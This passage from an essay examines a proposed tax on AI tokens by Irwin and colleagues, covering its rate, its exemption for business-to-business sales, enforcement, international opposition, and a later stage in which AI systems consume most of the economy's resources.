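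A tax could protect citizens by giving their government a financial reason to look after them. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. The location of the computers wouldn't matter, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

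Unlike income from oil, a tax on what people buy raises money only while they can afford to buy things. This gives a government some interest in its citizens' prosperity, but probably not enough if they have no wages. If the government gave each citizen 100 and they spent it all on AI services, it would get back less than 10 in tax, so it would save money by ending the payments. The tax could fund part of their support, but votes or fear of unrest would still have to motivate the government to provide it.

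Irwin and colleagues would apply the token tax only to final consumption, so that it doesn't discourage investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They also argue more generally for taxes that remove a firm's incentive to prefer automated labour to people. But because of the exemption, a department that replaced its analysts with a planning system would presumably pay no token tax on it, so the tax would do little to protect the analysts' jobs.

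Enforcement is another weak point. AI companies could report fewer tokens than they used, so Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to keep independent counts. If those counts proved unreliable, officials could charge a standard rate for each kind of model, much as Norway does with oil, or demand access to the model. Independent counts and standard rates still need research, so for now a government would have to rely on access to the models. These methods would not easily catch a company that ran a freely available model on its own machines.

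Powerful countries could also object. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened to respond with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one country alone, and they note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But such a group is itself a coalition of weaker parties, so a powerful country might be able to break it up with a few good offers to individual members.

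Even a well-enforced tax on consumption would work only while people did most of the consuming, and Irwin and colleagues propose it only for that stage. Drawing on Korinek and Lockwood, they describe a later stage in which AI systems use most of the economy's resources as well as producing its goods. Governments would then have to decide how much to take from the AI systems' capital, and government revenue would no longer depend on whether citizens had money to spend.
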